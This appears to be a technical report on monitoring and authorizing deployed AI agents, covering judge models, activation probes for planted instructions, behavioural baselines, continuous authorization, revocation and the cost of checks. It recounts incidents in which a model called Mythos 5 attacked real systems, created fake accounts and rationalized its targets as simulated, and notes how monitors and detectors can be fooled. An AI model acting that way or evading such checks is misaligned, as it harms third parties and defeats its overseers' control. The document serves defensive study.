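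Some tasks require a faithful agent to change its behaviour. Arike and colleagues, and later Menon and colleagues, told some agents to pursue a temporary goal first and then switch to the main one. An agent that obeyed would suddenly start buying different stocks, so a profile built during the first phase would flag it, while an agent that kept pursuing the temporary goal would still match the profile.

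### A second model as a judge

A second model can read the original request and judge whether each proposed action still serves it. In the email example, it could accept the search as reasonable because the database had failed. If the harness waits for the verdict before carrying out an action, it adds the delay of one model call, but a judge that reads the record afterwards can only report what has already happened.

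The judge needs its own copy of the request and the rules. If it gets only the agent's summary, it won't have the manager's instruction either, because compaction removed it.

Saebo and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a judge, with simple pattern matching. The patterns checked, for example, whether the agent's code contained the setting that anonymizes user records. They were more reliable than the judge, which varied in how well it recognized intentional drift. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the judge had to decide whether a violation was deliberate, while the patterns only had to find it. Still, using a model to interpret a rule seems to have little benefit when the rule can be written as a pattern.

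Judges also disagree with one another. When Chen asked three models whether a summary still contained a rule, pairs of them agreed 62% to 83% of the time, and one model gave the same answer for every summary. Salle and colleagues found that compaction had lost 19% of users' instructions according to one judge and 24.5% according to another. Deciding whether an action serves a purpose is presumably harder than either task.

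Judging each action separately also misses what the agent fails to do. In the goal-switching tests by Menon and colleagues, several models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones, so a check of each purchase would have missed the problem.

The AISI incident raises a further problem, because a judge may accept the agent's excuse. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor evidence, that the people it was attacking were simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding tools that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the errors always favoured continuing the attack.

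Anthropic had a similar incident with Mythos 5. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the monitor Anthropic used to review records afterwards would probably have missed it, because the model's reasoning made the actions look justified. Searching the reasoning for admissions of harm wouldn't be enough either. In the AISI experiments, models that went on to attack had explicitly considered real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model.

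Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides some evidence about judges at a very large scale. It describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents. It missed a group of records that contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic discovered only in August.

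Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed on 9.2 million records (1.9%) for Claude to review. This found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but it isn't enough to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many incidents the search missed. The first miss came from searching the wrong records, so a more accurate judge wouldn't have prevented it.

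### Signs inside the model

The remaining approach examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get My Drift?*, developed it to catch instructions hidden in documents. For the accounts agent, it would work like this:

1. The model reads the finance manager's request, and software records the activations, *a*<sub>before</sub>.
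2. The model reads the same request followed by the invoice, and the software records *a*<sub>after</sub>.
3. The software subtracts one from the other. An ordinary invoice should change the activations in a different way from one that gives the model a new task.
4. A classifier multiplies each number in the difference by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total passes a threshold, the harness holds the invoice back.

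This simple classifier separated clean documents from ones with planted instructions almost perfectly, as measured by AUC, on kinds of data it hadn't trained on. It also detected types of attack absent from its training data. It runs before the agent acts, so it could in principle stop the 11:30 payment, which a profile of tool calls would probably miss.

If the threshold wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents, an agent reading 300 clean invoices in a morning would hold back about three of them. The method also needs access to the model's activations. A company that runs an open-weight model has that access, but one that uses a commercial model over the network usually doesn't, so the provider would have to run the check.

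The design assumes that a particular piece of text causes the change. That assumption fits a command in an invoice better than it fits slow drift, where no single document is responsible, or a rule being left out of a summary. It fits Mythos 5's attack worst, because the model was working on its assigned task and a classifier trained to detect a new task might have found none.

All of these detectors can be deceived, whether by an attacker or by the agent itself.

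### Proposals for behavioural attestation

Some writers want an agent's access to depend on its behaviour. An undated O'Reilly article calls this "behavioral attestation". A company would record how an agent behaves when it passes review, then keep comparing the live agent with that baseline. Small differences would bring closer monitoring, larger ones would restrict the agent's access, and severe ones would suspend it.

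The article's main example is a research agent that has changed after six weeks in use. It sends more queries to secondary search services, sounds more certain about ambiguous questions and leaves out conflicting evidence. Nobody has attacked it and its credentials are still valid. This is a realistic problem. The article treats some drift as legitimate adaptation, so the graduated response is sensible.

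But the word "attestation" overstates how conclusive a behavioural comparison is. A hardware measurement either matches the approved software or it doesn't, whereas a behavioural comparison only gives a score. The O'Reilly article gives no thresholds or error rates for that score. Signing it would show who calculated it and that nobody had altered it since, but wouldn't make it more accurate.

Some of the proposed signals would also be easier for a company to measure than others. Software can count queries to each search service, but someone can notice missing evidence only if they know what the agent should have found. That means giving the same question to a person or another model.

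*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's identity into four layers: its model, its cryptographic keys, the person responsible for it and a "behavioural fingerprint". The paper offers a formal proof that the behavioural layer can detect tampering, under stated assumptions. But this layer is designed to expose a swapped model, so it doesn't help when the expected model is following the wrong instruction. The design also leaves out trusted hardware, so a service needs some other reason to believe the measurements it receives.

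Choosing a baseline is a problem in any version. A fixed baseline will become outdated as suppliers, tools and prompts change, causing more and more false alarms. If the system instead updates the baseline from recent behaviour, slow drift will come to count as normal. A person could approve each update, but would have to judge whether the new behaviour was acceptable, which the score was supposed to determine.

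A matching profile also means only that the agent is behaving as it did when the company approved it. If Mythos 5 had been reviewed only on easy challenges, the baseline would have contained no fake accounts or malicious code, and reviewers would have had no warning of what the model might do when a challenge seemed impossible. If the review had included hard challenges but nobody had read the records closely, the attacks might have become part of the approved profile.

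## Authorizing each action against current conditions

The company can stop the 12:20 payment to the frozen supplier by checking, before each consequential action, whether the authority for that action still holds. Checking the agent itself wouldn't stop the payment, because the agent hasn't changed. The authority check doesn't require the company to recognize the agent, so it also limits the damage when the company fails to do so. A thief with a copied token, or a substituted model, can make only the payments that the current rules allow.

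### Decisions that continue during use

Security researchers developed this idea long before there were AI agents. In 2004 Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, set out usage control (UCON), with e-books, music files and medical records in mind. In the older model of access control, a right exists whether or not anyone is using it, and it permits repeated access until somebody revokes it. Under UCON, the system can repeat the decision while the access continues. The decision depends on:

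- authorizations, which rest on facts about the requester and the resource, such as the accounts agent's remaining budget or a supplier's status
- obligations, which are things somebody has to do, such as recording a reason for each payment
- conditions, which concern the surroundings, such as whether the bank's fraud service is working

Using a resource can also change the facts, as when buying an e-book reduces the buyer's balance. If the finance manager gave the accounts agent $60,000 for the morning, a $5,000 request that passed at 10:00 might fail at noon even if no one had edited a rule. A condition may also lapse during use, and the system can then withdraw access, as the survey *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (2022) explains.

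*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) describes UCON as the closest ancestor of its approach, but notes that UCON didn't account for agents choosing their own operations, or for effects that often occur in other people's systems. Someone with an e-book can read or perhaps print it, whereas an agent told to pay suppliers might also email them or edit their records. A company can close a file at any time, but it may not be able to take back a payment that the bank has accepted.

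### From evidence to authority

UCON decides whether a use may continue. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, published in November, extends it to decide how much freedom an agent should have at the moment. For the accounts agent, the design would work like this:

1. The finance manager sets a ceiling, such as payments of up to $5,000 to approved suppliers. Only an authorized change to the ceiling itself can raise it.
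2. The system collects evidence about the agent and its surroundings. This might include a test on old invoices, a recent check of the model's identity and the score from a drift detector.
3. Evidence counts only if it is both valid (genuine and in date) and applicable (the present situation matches the one the evidence is about).
4. The evidence that counts supports claims, such as "this agent matches invoices reliably".
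5. The company's policy turns the supported claims into the agent's effective authority, which can't exceed the ceiling.
6. Whenever the effective authority changes, up or down, the system increases a version number, which Shajari calls the authority epoch.
7. Each approved action carries the version number under which the system approved it. Before letting the action through, the policy enforcement point compares this with the current number.

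The distinction in step 3 is the most useful part of the design. In symbols, a piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*<sub>t</sub>)

where *X*<sub>t</sub> is the present state of the agent and its surroundings. When the provider swaps the model at 10:15, the company's test report on the original model is still genuine and in date, but it now describes a different model. The company doesn't have to prove that the new model is worse. It only has to notice that its reason for trusting the old one no longer applies. The same reasoning works when the agent hasn't changed at all. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent passed its tests in calm markets and loses authority when prices become more volatile than anything in those tests.

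In another example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, so the current version becomes 42. When a worker program takes the order from the queue, the enforcement point rejects it because its version number is out of date. A system that reacted only to policy edits would have let the order through, because nobody had edited a policy. The agent can request approval again, but the system must then repeat the whole decision under version 42.

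When a single version number covers all of an agent's authority, one change can invalidate unrelated approvals. Suppose 40 approved payments are waiting when the purchasing department freezes a supplier. If the company removes that supplier from the agent's authority, the version number changes and all 40 payments need new approval, even if only one is for the frozen supplier. Shajari's design therefore includes a separate, optional version number for changes that affect particular approvals but not the agent's general authority. The prototype doesn't implement this second number, although a supplier hold is a natural use for it.

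### Six tests with a simulated broker

Shajari tested the design in a trading program with a simulated broker:

| What happened | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent requested trades outside its ceiling | The system refused them before they reached the broker |
| A less-tested model replaced the original | The agent's authority narrowed |
| The market entered untested conditions | The maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stopped; both recovered when the market did |
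| The same market change occurred under two policies | One policy allowed $1,000 and no live trading, the other $5,000 with live trading |
| Someone changed the dashboard's visual theme | Nothing changed |
| Authority narrowed after the system had approved an order | The gateway refused the order and never called the broker |

These are software tests of rules that Shajari wrote, so they show that the program follows the design. They don't measure how often it would restrict a good agent by mistake, or whether it would respond to a change that nobody listed in advance. The queue in the version 41 example is only an illustration. The test presented an order approved under version 1 directly to a local gateway after the version number had risen to 2.

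Comparing two version numbers took about 0.08 microseconds, and recalculating the agent's authority took about 3.6. Shajari measured both in a preliminary set-up for security operations, not in the trading program. Like the token broker's speed, these figures exclude time spent on the network, on databases and on gathering evidence.

### The gap between the check and the payment

Suppose the system approves a $3,200 payment at 12:14, and the payment waits for a batch that goes to the bank at 12:30. The supplier hold arrives at 12:15, so sending the payment is now wrong even though the approval was correct at 12:14. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, calls this "Workflow Authorization Drift", according to Shajari. In its example, a procurement agent gets approval for a purchase, the user's spending limit falls, and the purchase still goes ahead on the old token.

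Checking later narrows the gap, but only some arrangements close it:

| Where the check happens | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| When the agent makes its request | Authority can lapse while the payment waits |
| Just before the company's software calls the bank | Authority can lapse between the check and the bank's acceptance |
| At the bank, which rejects old version numbers | The bank may not yet have the latest number |
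| In the same database transaction that records the payment | An outdated payment can't go through, but the authority record and the payment must share that transaction |

The check also has to cover the payment the bank actually receives. Shajari proposes attaching a hash of the important details, such as the payee and the amount, to each approval. The enforcement point would recalculate the hash from the final request and refuse the request if the hashes differed. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out that both sides must first write the request in the same standard form. Otherwise "$3,200" and "3200.00" would produce different hashes for the same payment. Shajari's prototype doesn't include this feature either.

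The resource, here the bank, has to enforce the decision itself, because a queue worker, an automatic retry or a sub-agent with its own token might reach it without passing the harness's check. This requires the bank's cooperation, though, and Shajari didn't test the design with any outside provider. Until banks accept version numbers from their customers, the company can make its last check just before sending the payment, and should route every payment through that check.

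### Why current permissions aren't enough

A system that checks every action needs an accurate record of who has authority, and a list of current permissions may not be enough. Suppose the company authorizes an operations manager to export payment records, and the manager passes that permission to the accounts agent. The agent can then export the records whether or not the company also authorized it directly. But if the company revokes the manager's permission, the agent should keep its access only if the company also authorized it directly.

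Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, show how much a list of current permissions can hide. With *N* people and agents below the organization that grants the permissions, at least

2<sup>*N*(*N*−1)/2</sup>

different sets of grants can give everyone the same access now and still require different decisions after some later revocation. For ten people and agents, this is 2<sup>45</sup>, or about 35 trillion. Storage isn't the problem, because 45 bits are enough to record which of these sets is the real one. The danger is a summary that keeps the permissions but drops where they came from.

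They then tested language models on pairs of cases like the export example. The two cases in a pair had the same current permissions and the same later revocation, but opposite correct answers, and a model solved the pair only if it got both right. Given an extract of the history limited to 256 tokens, three of the four open-weight models solved none of the 16 pairs, and the fourth solved 2. When the researchers added the correct decision from a trusted source, the models solved 15 or 16. Since this gave the models the answer, the result shows only that they can use it.

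GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs from the full history and none from the extracts. The extracts were identical within each of those pairs, so no model could have solved the pairs from them. In another test, two models kept their own notes of up to 1,024 tokens as permissions changed. They solved 57 and 61 of 96 pairs from these notes, and 94 and 88 from an exact record that also fitted within the limit. Permissions are therefore better kept outside the agent's memory, as are the rules that compaction can drop.

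A Qwen model faced two separate sets of 128 cases, one with an authorization check that only gave advice and one with a check that could block actions. The model attempted eight unauthorized actions in each set. All eight went ahead when the check was advisory, and none did when it could block them. The blocking check didn't improve the model's judgment, as the model solved no pairs in either set. It stopped the actions because it used a trusted record outside the model.

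### Permissions that end with the subtask

A permission can also outlast its purpose within a single task. The accounts agent might need one supplier's contract to settle a disputed price, then have no further reason to open it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, calls this leftover permission "lingering authority" and tests a system, PORTICO, that removes it. Expiry times handle this badly because a token can remain valid after the task is complete (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026).

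PORTICO is for coding agents. Someone first writes a task contract, which lists what the agent can use from the start, what it may request later, what it may never touch and which events end a temporary permission. In the main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to two files:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test.
2. It requests the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues a temporary handle, which works only for that file and that use.
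3. The agent edits the second file through the handle.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handle.
5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

The model can't extend or end a permission by writing that it has finished a subtask. PORTICO accepts only events from trusted sources, such as the result of a test that PORTICO itself started.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reread a file after permission had ended and all six attempts to write to a file with an old handle. The other version allowed all of them. Each version did what it was built to do, so the results confirm that cancellation works but give little evidence of how often agents misuse old permissions.

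Broader tests, mostly with the model Qwen3-Coder 30B, measured the trade-offs of tighter permissions. In 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources, agents with full access broke the contract in every run. A fixed list of allowed tools and files reduced this to 82% of runs, and PORTICO reduced it to zero. But the same contract set PORTICO's rules and defined the violations, so this result can't show that the contract was good.

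On ordinary coding tasks that needed extra files, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs (87%), compared with 180 (97%) for the fixed list. Without the ability to request more access, it completed only 21%. A starting set of permissions narrow enough to be safe is therefore often too narrow for the job, and most of the benefit comes from letting the agent request more. Cancelling permissions can also keep agents from finishing. In a supplementary test on real software projects, agents finished 31 of 42 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a permission too early, and some agents didn't request it again.

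### What to do after a failed check

Stopping the agent is only one response, and it often halts useful work. In Shajari's market test, the agent could still analyse shares and propose small orders after losing the right to trade. The accounts agent could also keep preparing payments for a person to release. Shajari's design distinguishes a refusal from a hold, which waits for a missing condition, and from an escalation, which needs someone else's decision.

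A person's approval should be as narrow as the problem that prompted it. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents in which approval is an additional requirement and can't take the agent beyond the limits of its task. The system can also issue a permission that works only once. NIST's warning about too many approval requests also applies here. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that tired users start granting broad "remember my approval" permissions, which recreate the stale authority that the checks were meant to remove.

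Withdrawing all of an agent's authority is hard once it has delegated work. Suppose the accounts agent has asked a sub-agent to schedule payments, and the finance manager cancels the task at 11:00. The harness confirms the cancellation, the identity service revokes the token, and the agent's program exits. A message the sub-agent queued at 10:58 can still trigger a scheduled payment.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a way to establish that the withdrawn authority can no longer cause anything new:

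1. A central record retires the finance manager's grant, so nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Every service that could still act on the grant installs a block, which they call a fence.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before its fence went up, and which messages it sent or received.
4. A coordinator matches the messages, so that none is still travelling between two services that both report having nothing left to do.

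The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If a service doesn't respond, or can't report what it has accepted, the result is indeterminate, however long the coordinator waits. The method also allows work that others have authorized to continue. If the payroll department has separately authorized the same sub-agent, the sub-agent can continue under payroll's grant, but it has to switch to that grant explicitly. Otherwise it might keep using the finance manager's authority while appearing to use payroll's.

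Zhu and Wang's prototype produced the expected result in all 17 tests, none of which used real outside services. An already scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that retired the grant centrally but installed no fence. Runs that both retired the grant centrally and installed a fence blocked the action. This is further evidence for enforcing decisions at the resource, since a correct central record alone didn't stop the action.

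Shutting down an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. A payment that the bank accepted at 10:59 remains paid, and the company has to ask for the money back. Unfinished actions can be worse. Zhou and Zhang note that a missing acknowledgement leaves the outcome uncertain, and that a retry may repeat the operation. If the accounts agent loses its connection just after sending a payment, its replacement might pay the supplier twice. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique identifier, so that the bank can recognize the second request as a repeat. The company should have this in place before it starts stopping agents automatically, since every interruption could cause a duplicate payment.

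### Harm within the rules

Even perfect enforcement won't stop a harmful action that the policy permits. The accounts agent can pay a fraudulent $4,000 invoice from an approved supplier, and every check will pass. A stricter policy might have stopped the agents in the UK AI Security Institute's test from creating fake accounts, but somebody would have had to anticipate that behaviour.

Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. An agent that may pay up to $5,000 without approval can split a $7,000 invoice into two payments of $3,500. An agent that may read salary records and email suppliers can leak the salaries. To catch these combinations, the system has to record earlier actions or track where information goes. Zhou and Zhang describe one system, Bounded Agents, that keeps a history and a budget for each session and rejects prohibited combinations. It can guarantee this only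 if it decides on one action at a time. If $5,000 remains in the budget and the system checks two $4,000 payments at the same time, both could pass before either reduces the balance. Combinations across several agents are harder to catch, and Shajari leaves them for future work.

All of these systems depend on someone writing the rules. PORTICO needs a contract for each task. Shajari's design needs a list of which evidence depends on which facts, and it won't respond to a change that the list doesn't cover. Santos-Grueiro found that eight templates could reproduce 35 of 36 contract structures, which suggests that companies could reuse much of the work. But the study didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

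A language model could draft the rules from the user's request. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends turning such requests into a policy that people can review, with each permission naming the resource, the operation, any limits on its values, the expiry time and the approvals it needs. It treats detecting ambiguous requests as an open research problem. An instruction to "pay the usual suppliers" must become a list of bank accounts before a gate can enforce it, and a mistake in that list will pass every later check.

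## What continuous checking costs to run

An authorization broker can check a payment against the agent's permissions in a few microseconds, but testing the model's identity can take minutes, and an approval takes a reviewer half a minute. Computing time and model calls are usually a smaller burden than false alarms, outdated reference samples and tired reviewers.

### Delay and extra model calls

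Checks that only apply rules hardly slow an agent down, even when the rules concern the whole task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for permitted actions that are harmful in combination, such as putting private data in a file and then emailing it to an approved auditor. The monitor records which files each new file came from and compares the effect of the next action with the user's restrictions. It made no model calls, and a check took a median of 24 milliseconds, which would add about 1% to the running time of an agent that acts every two seconds.

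When the monitor could block actions, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52, and another in 7 instead of 58. Each agent also finished four fewer of its 120 ordinary tasks. More ordinary tasks went unfinished when the monitor received incomplete logs, because it blocked whatever it couldn't assess. Only 76.7% were finished in that case.

Some decisions need a model's judgment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews a coding agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers to reduce the number of model calls. Reading and searching files need no review. Neither do edits inside the project folder, since the user can undo them. The classifier reviews everything else, such as shell commands and web requests. It starts with a one-word verdict and reasons at length only if the verdict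 is to block.

Nobody has published a price for LIDAR, the identity test that uses six small coding jobs, but two papers report the cost of similar runs. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), 288 short Claude Code runs cost $5.89 at list price, or about 2 cents each. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026), where the agent traced bugs to the edits that caused them, a run cost 16.6 cents and took 50 seconds on average. At those rates, a LIDAR check would cost between 12 cents and $1.00 and take about five minutes if the jobs ran one after another.

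| Check | Time | Other cost per check |
|---|---|---|
| Token broker (Dantuluri and Sundi, vendor's figure) | 2.6 microseconds, plus any network trip | None |
| Monitor that tracks data (Hossain and colleagues) | 24 milliseconds | None |
| Action classifier (Anthropic, vendor's account) | Not published | One short model call, sometimes a longer one |
| CAPTA's multiple-choice questions | One exchange with the agent | $0.05–$0.14 |
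| AgentProv (Wang and colleagues) | Under two minutes at 20 queries at a time | 500–1,000 queries, under $1 |
| LIDAR | About five minutes | Six agent runs, roughly $0.12–$1.00 |
| Human approval (Hossain and colleagues) | 16–39 seconds | A person's attention |

### Keeping the reference samples current

LIDAR's 90 reference runs for each model in each harness would cost about $2 to $15 at the same prices. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* reports nearly the same accuracy with 54 runs, 93.99% compared with 95.14% for 90. Recognizing unknown models takes much more data. The published test used 16 known models and four others for calibration, which comes to 3,240 runs for one harness, or about $66 to $540.

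These samples go out of date quickly. Claude Code was at version 2.1.205 in mid-July 2026, and *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, a paper from November, records version 2.1.330. If the company collected 90 new runs for one model at each of those 125 version steps, it would pay between $230 and $1,900. A company with a payment agent can afford that. Collecting the runs before each update goes live is harder, but otherwise the check compares the agent's behaviour under the new harness with samples from the old one.

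Switching to a new model can also require a new harness. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, had fixed its harness at Claude Code 2.1.206 when Claude Opus 5 came out. That version couldn't run Opus 5, and repeating every earlier test on a newer version would have been costly, so the researchers used 2.1.220 for Opus 5 alone. A company in the same position would have to replace its samples for the model and the harness at the same time. If the agent then behaved differently, the company couldn't easily tell which change was responsible.

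Providers can also change settings, such as how much the model reasons before it answers. In *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), checks that had samples from only one configuration wrongly flagged 68.6% of honest tests of the model Qwen3.5-27B. With samples from all nine permitted configurations, the same checks wrongly flagged 1.4%.

Collecting four times as much evidence per test raised the single-configuration check's average false alarm rate across six set-ups from 23.7% to 37.0%. A larger sample detects any difference more reliably, including a harmless one. A company that responds to doubtful results by running longer tests may therefore accuse its provider more often.

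CertClaim avoids this by raising an alarm only if no single permitted configuration explains all the evidence. It needs samples for six to nine configurations, which takes 144 to 864 runs per model, costing about $3 to $143. The test tasks also need replacing. After seeing ten leaked tests, a simple classifier recognized at least 99.6% of the artificial tests but at most 1.1% of those built from real software problems. A provider could therefore have answered the artificial tests with the genuine model.

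### When nearly every alarm is false

Suppose a company makes 10,000 LIDAR checks on an agent that runs in the OpenCode harness, and the provider has substituted another model in 10 of them. In LIDAR's open-set test on OpenCode, 75.83% of samples from known models passed under the right name, and 15.00% of samples from unknown models passed as one of the known ones. The company would get:

- 8.5 real alarms (85% of 10)
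- about 2,415 false alarms (24.17% of 9,990)

Only about one alarm in 285 would be real. If staff spent ten minutes on each alarm, the company would pay for about 47 hours of work for every substitution it found.

The calculation assumes that one check in 1,000 meets a substitute, that LIDAR has samples of the right model but not of the substitute, and that the published rates hold for this company. It slightly understates detection, because a substitute that LIDAR mistakes for the wrong known model would still cause an alarm. Repeating or combining tests changes the result a good deal:

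| Procedure | Substitutions caught, of 10 | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LIDAR check | 8.5 | 2,415 | 1 in 285 |
| LIDAR calibrated to accept fewer unknown models | 9.8 | 4,121 | 1 in 424 |
| Two LIDAR failures in a row | 7.2 | 584 | 1 in 82 |
| Three LIDAR failures in a row | 6.1 | 141 | 1 in 24 |
| LIDAR, then AgentProv with 20% false alarms | 8.5 | 483 | 1 in 58 |
| LIDAR, then AgentProv with 5% false alarms | 8.5 | 121 | 1 in 15 |
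| CertClaim with 1% false alarms | 9.7 | 100 | 1 in 11 |

The rows for repeated and combined tests assume independent errors, which is optimistic because outdated samples could make an honest run fail every time. The AgentProv rows also assume that it catches every substitute. AgentProv is designed to have a 5% false alarm rate, but Lu and colleagues measured 20.0% with their own version of the test. CertClaim's figure is an average over 18 set-ups and depends on the company knowing every configuration its provider may use.

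Even so, following up a failed cheap test with a different test seems much better than acting on a single failure. The second test runs only after the first one fails, so it adds little to the running cost.

### How often to check

More frequent checks find a problem sooner but cost more and cause more false alarms. A simple formula can balance the two. Let

- *f* be the number of checks an hour
- *c* the cost of one check
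- *q* the chance that a check on an honest agent raises an alarm
- *a* the cost of a false alarm
- *r* the chance that a compromise begins in a given hour
- *L* the loss for each hour that a compromise goes unnoticed

Each check costs *c* plus an average of *qa* in false alarms, so checking costs (*c* + *qa*)*f* an hour. The checks are 1/*f* hours apart. A compromise can begin at any moment between two of them, so it lasts 1/(2*f*) hours on average before the next check finds it. The total is

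hourly cost = (*c* + *qa*)*f* + *rL*/(2*f*)

The first term rises with *f* and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest frequency:

*f* = √(*rL* / (2(*c* + *qa*)))

Suppose a check costs $0.05, 1% of checks raise a false alarm, and each false alarm costs $5. Suppose also that a compromise begins once every 1,000 hours on average and costs $10,000 an hour, or two payments at the accounts agent's limit. Then *f* is √50, or about seven checks an hour.

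| Checks per hour | Checks and false alarms | Expected loss | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 | $5.00 | $5.10 |
| 7 | $0.70 | $0.71 | $1.41 |
| 60 | $6.00 | $0.08 | $6.08 |
| 1,800 (every action) | $180.00 | Under $0.01 | $180.00 |

These inputs are only illustrative. The least certain is *r*, since nobody has good figures for how often agents are compromised. The best checking frequency varies with the square root of *r*, which reduces the effect of a wrong guess. If the risk is four times as high, the best frequency only doubles.

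The formula also assumes that every check on a compromised agent detects the compromise. If each check independently detects it with probability *d*, the average delay becomes (1/*d* − 1/2)/*f*. With LIDAR's rates on OpenCode, checks at $0.12 each and the other inputs unchanged, the best frequency falls to about two checks an hour and the total cost rises to $6.00. False alarms account for most of the increase. Checking more often won't help if the check can't distinguish a particular substitute from the genuine model at all.

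Losses don't always build up steadily. A thief may make one $5,000 payment and leave, and a check ten minutes later would only discover the loss. The company can prevent it only by checking the payment itself.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a person supervising an agent. Its model adds up the time the person spends confirming that the work is right, finding the first mistake and correcting it, plus the time the agent spends redoing the later steps. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the check points that minimize the total time. These needn't be evenly spaced, since a step that often goes wrong needs an earlier check than a reliable one.

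In a test with 48 people, checking at the recommended points reduced task time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The researchers fixed the agent's speed and mistakes in advance, so the time saved on real work could be quite different. The model also covers only mistakes that the agent can correct by redoing the work, which excludes most payments.

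### People as the fallback

Many systems send doubtful cases to a person, but people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts (an earlier Anthropic figure was 93%). Most prompts concern safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

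Anthropic also tested whether people notice danger. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

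The classifier missed only six of the commands that testers caught. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so human review would have added almost nothing. These are a vendor's figures in support of its own product, and the testers weren't working on projects they cared about, but the gap is probably too large for those two facts to explain fully.

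Independent evidence is less bleak. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of them harmful:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The user's original restrictions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
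| The same facts, organized around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better evidence clearly helped, but it doubled the time per decision and led people to refuse slightly more of the legitimate requests. It is uncertain whether organizing the facts works better than listing them, because the range of plausible values includes no difference in harmful approvals. The volunteers made only 12 decisions each, and half the requests they saw were harmful, so they were probably more alert than someone who sees one harmful request a month.

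People also avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear.

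*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from tiredness or a deadline rather than trust. A system that learns permanent permissions from a run of approvals could therefore mistake tiredness or time pressure for trust. But users who approve fewer actions by hand don't always pay less attention. In Anthropic figures reposted by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, experienced users used full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often.

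### What automatic approval changes

Automatic review removes most prompts, but it makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the one-word verdict wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The longer review cut this to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. But the full procedure missed 17% of actions in which an agent had overstepped its user's wishes, while the one-word verdict alone missed 6.6%. There were only 52 such actions, so both miss rates are rough. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

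The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Leaving them out also shortens the input, which then takes less compute to process.

After a false alarm, the agent usually retries once, because it learns why the classifier blocked the action and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If no user is present, the program stops. The 20-block limit could be a problem for long tasks. If the accounts agent acted every two seconds and every action went to the classifier, a 0.4% false alarm rate would use up the 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions, shortly before noon. An agent that works unattended for days would need a limit per hour instead.

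Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work, but its result is in the same direction.

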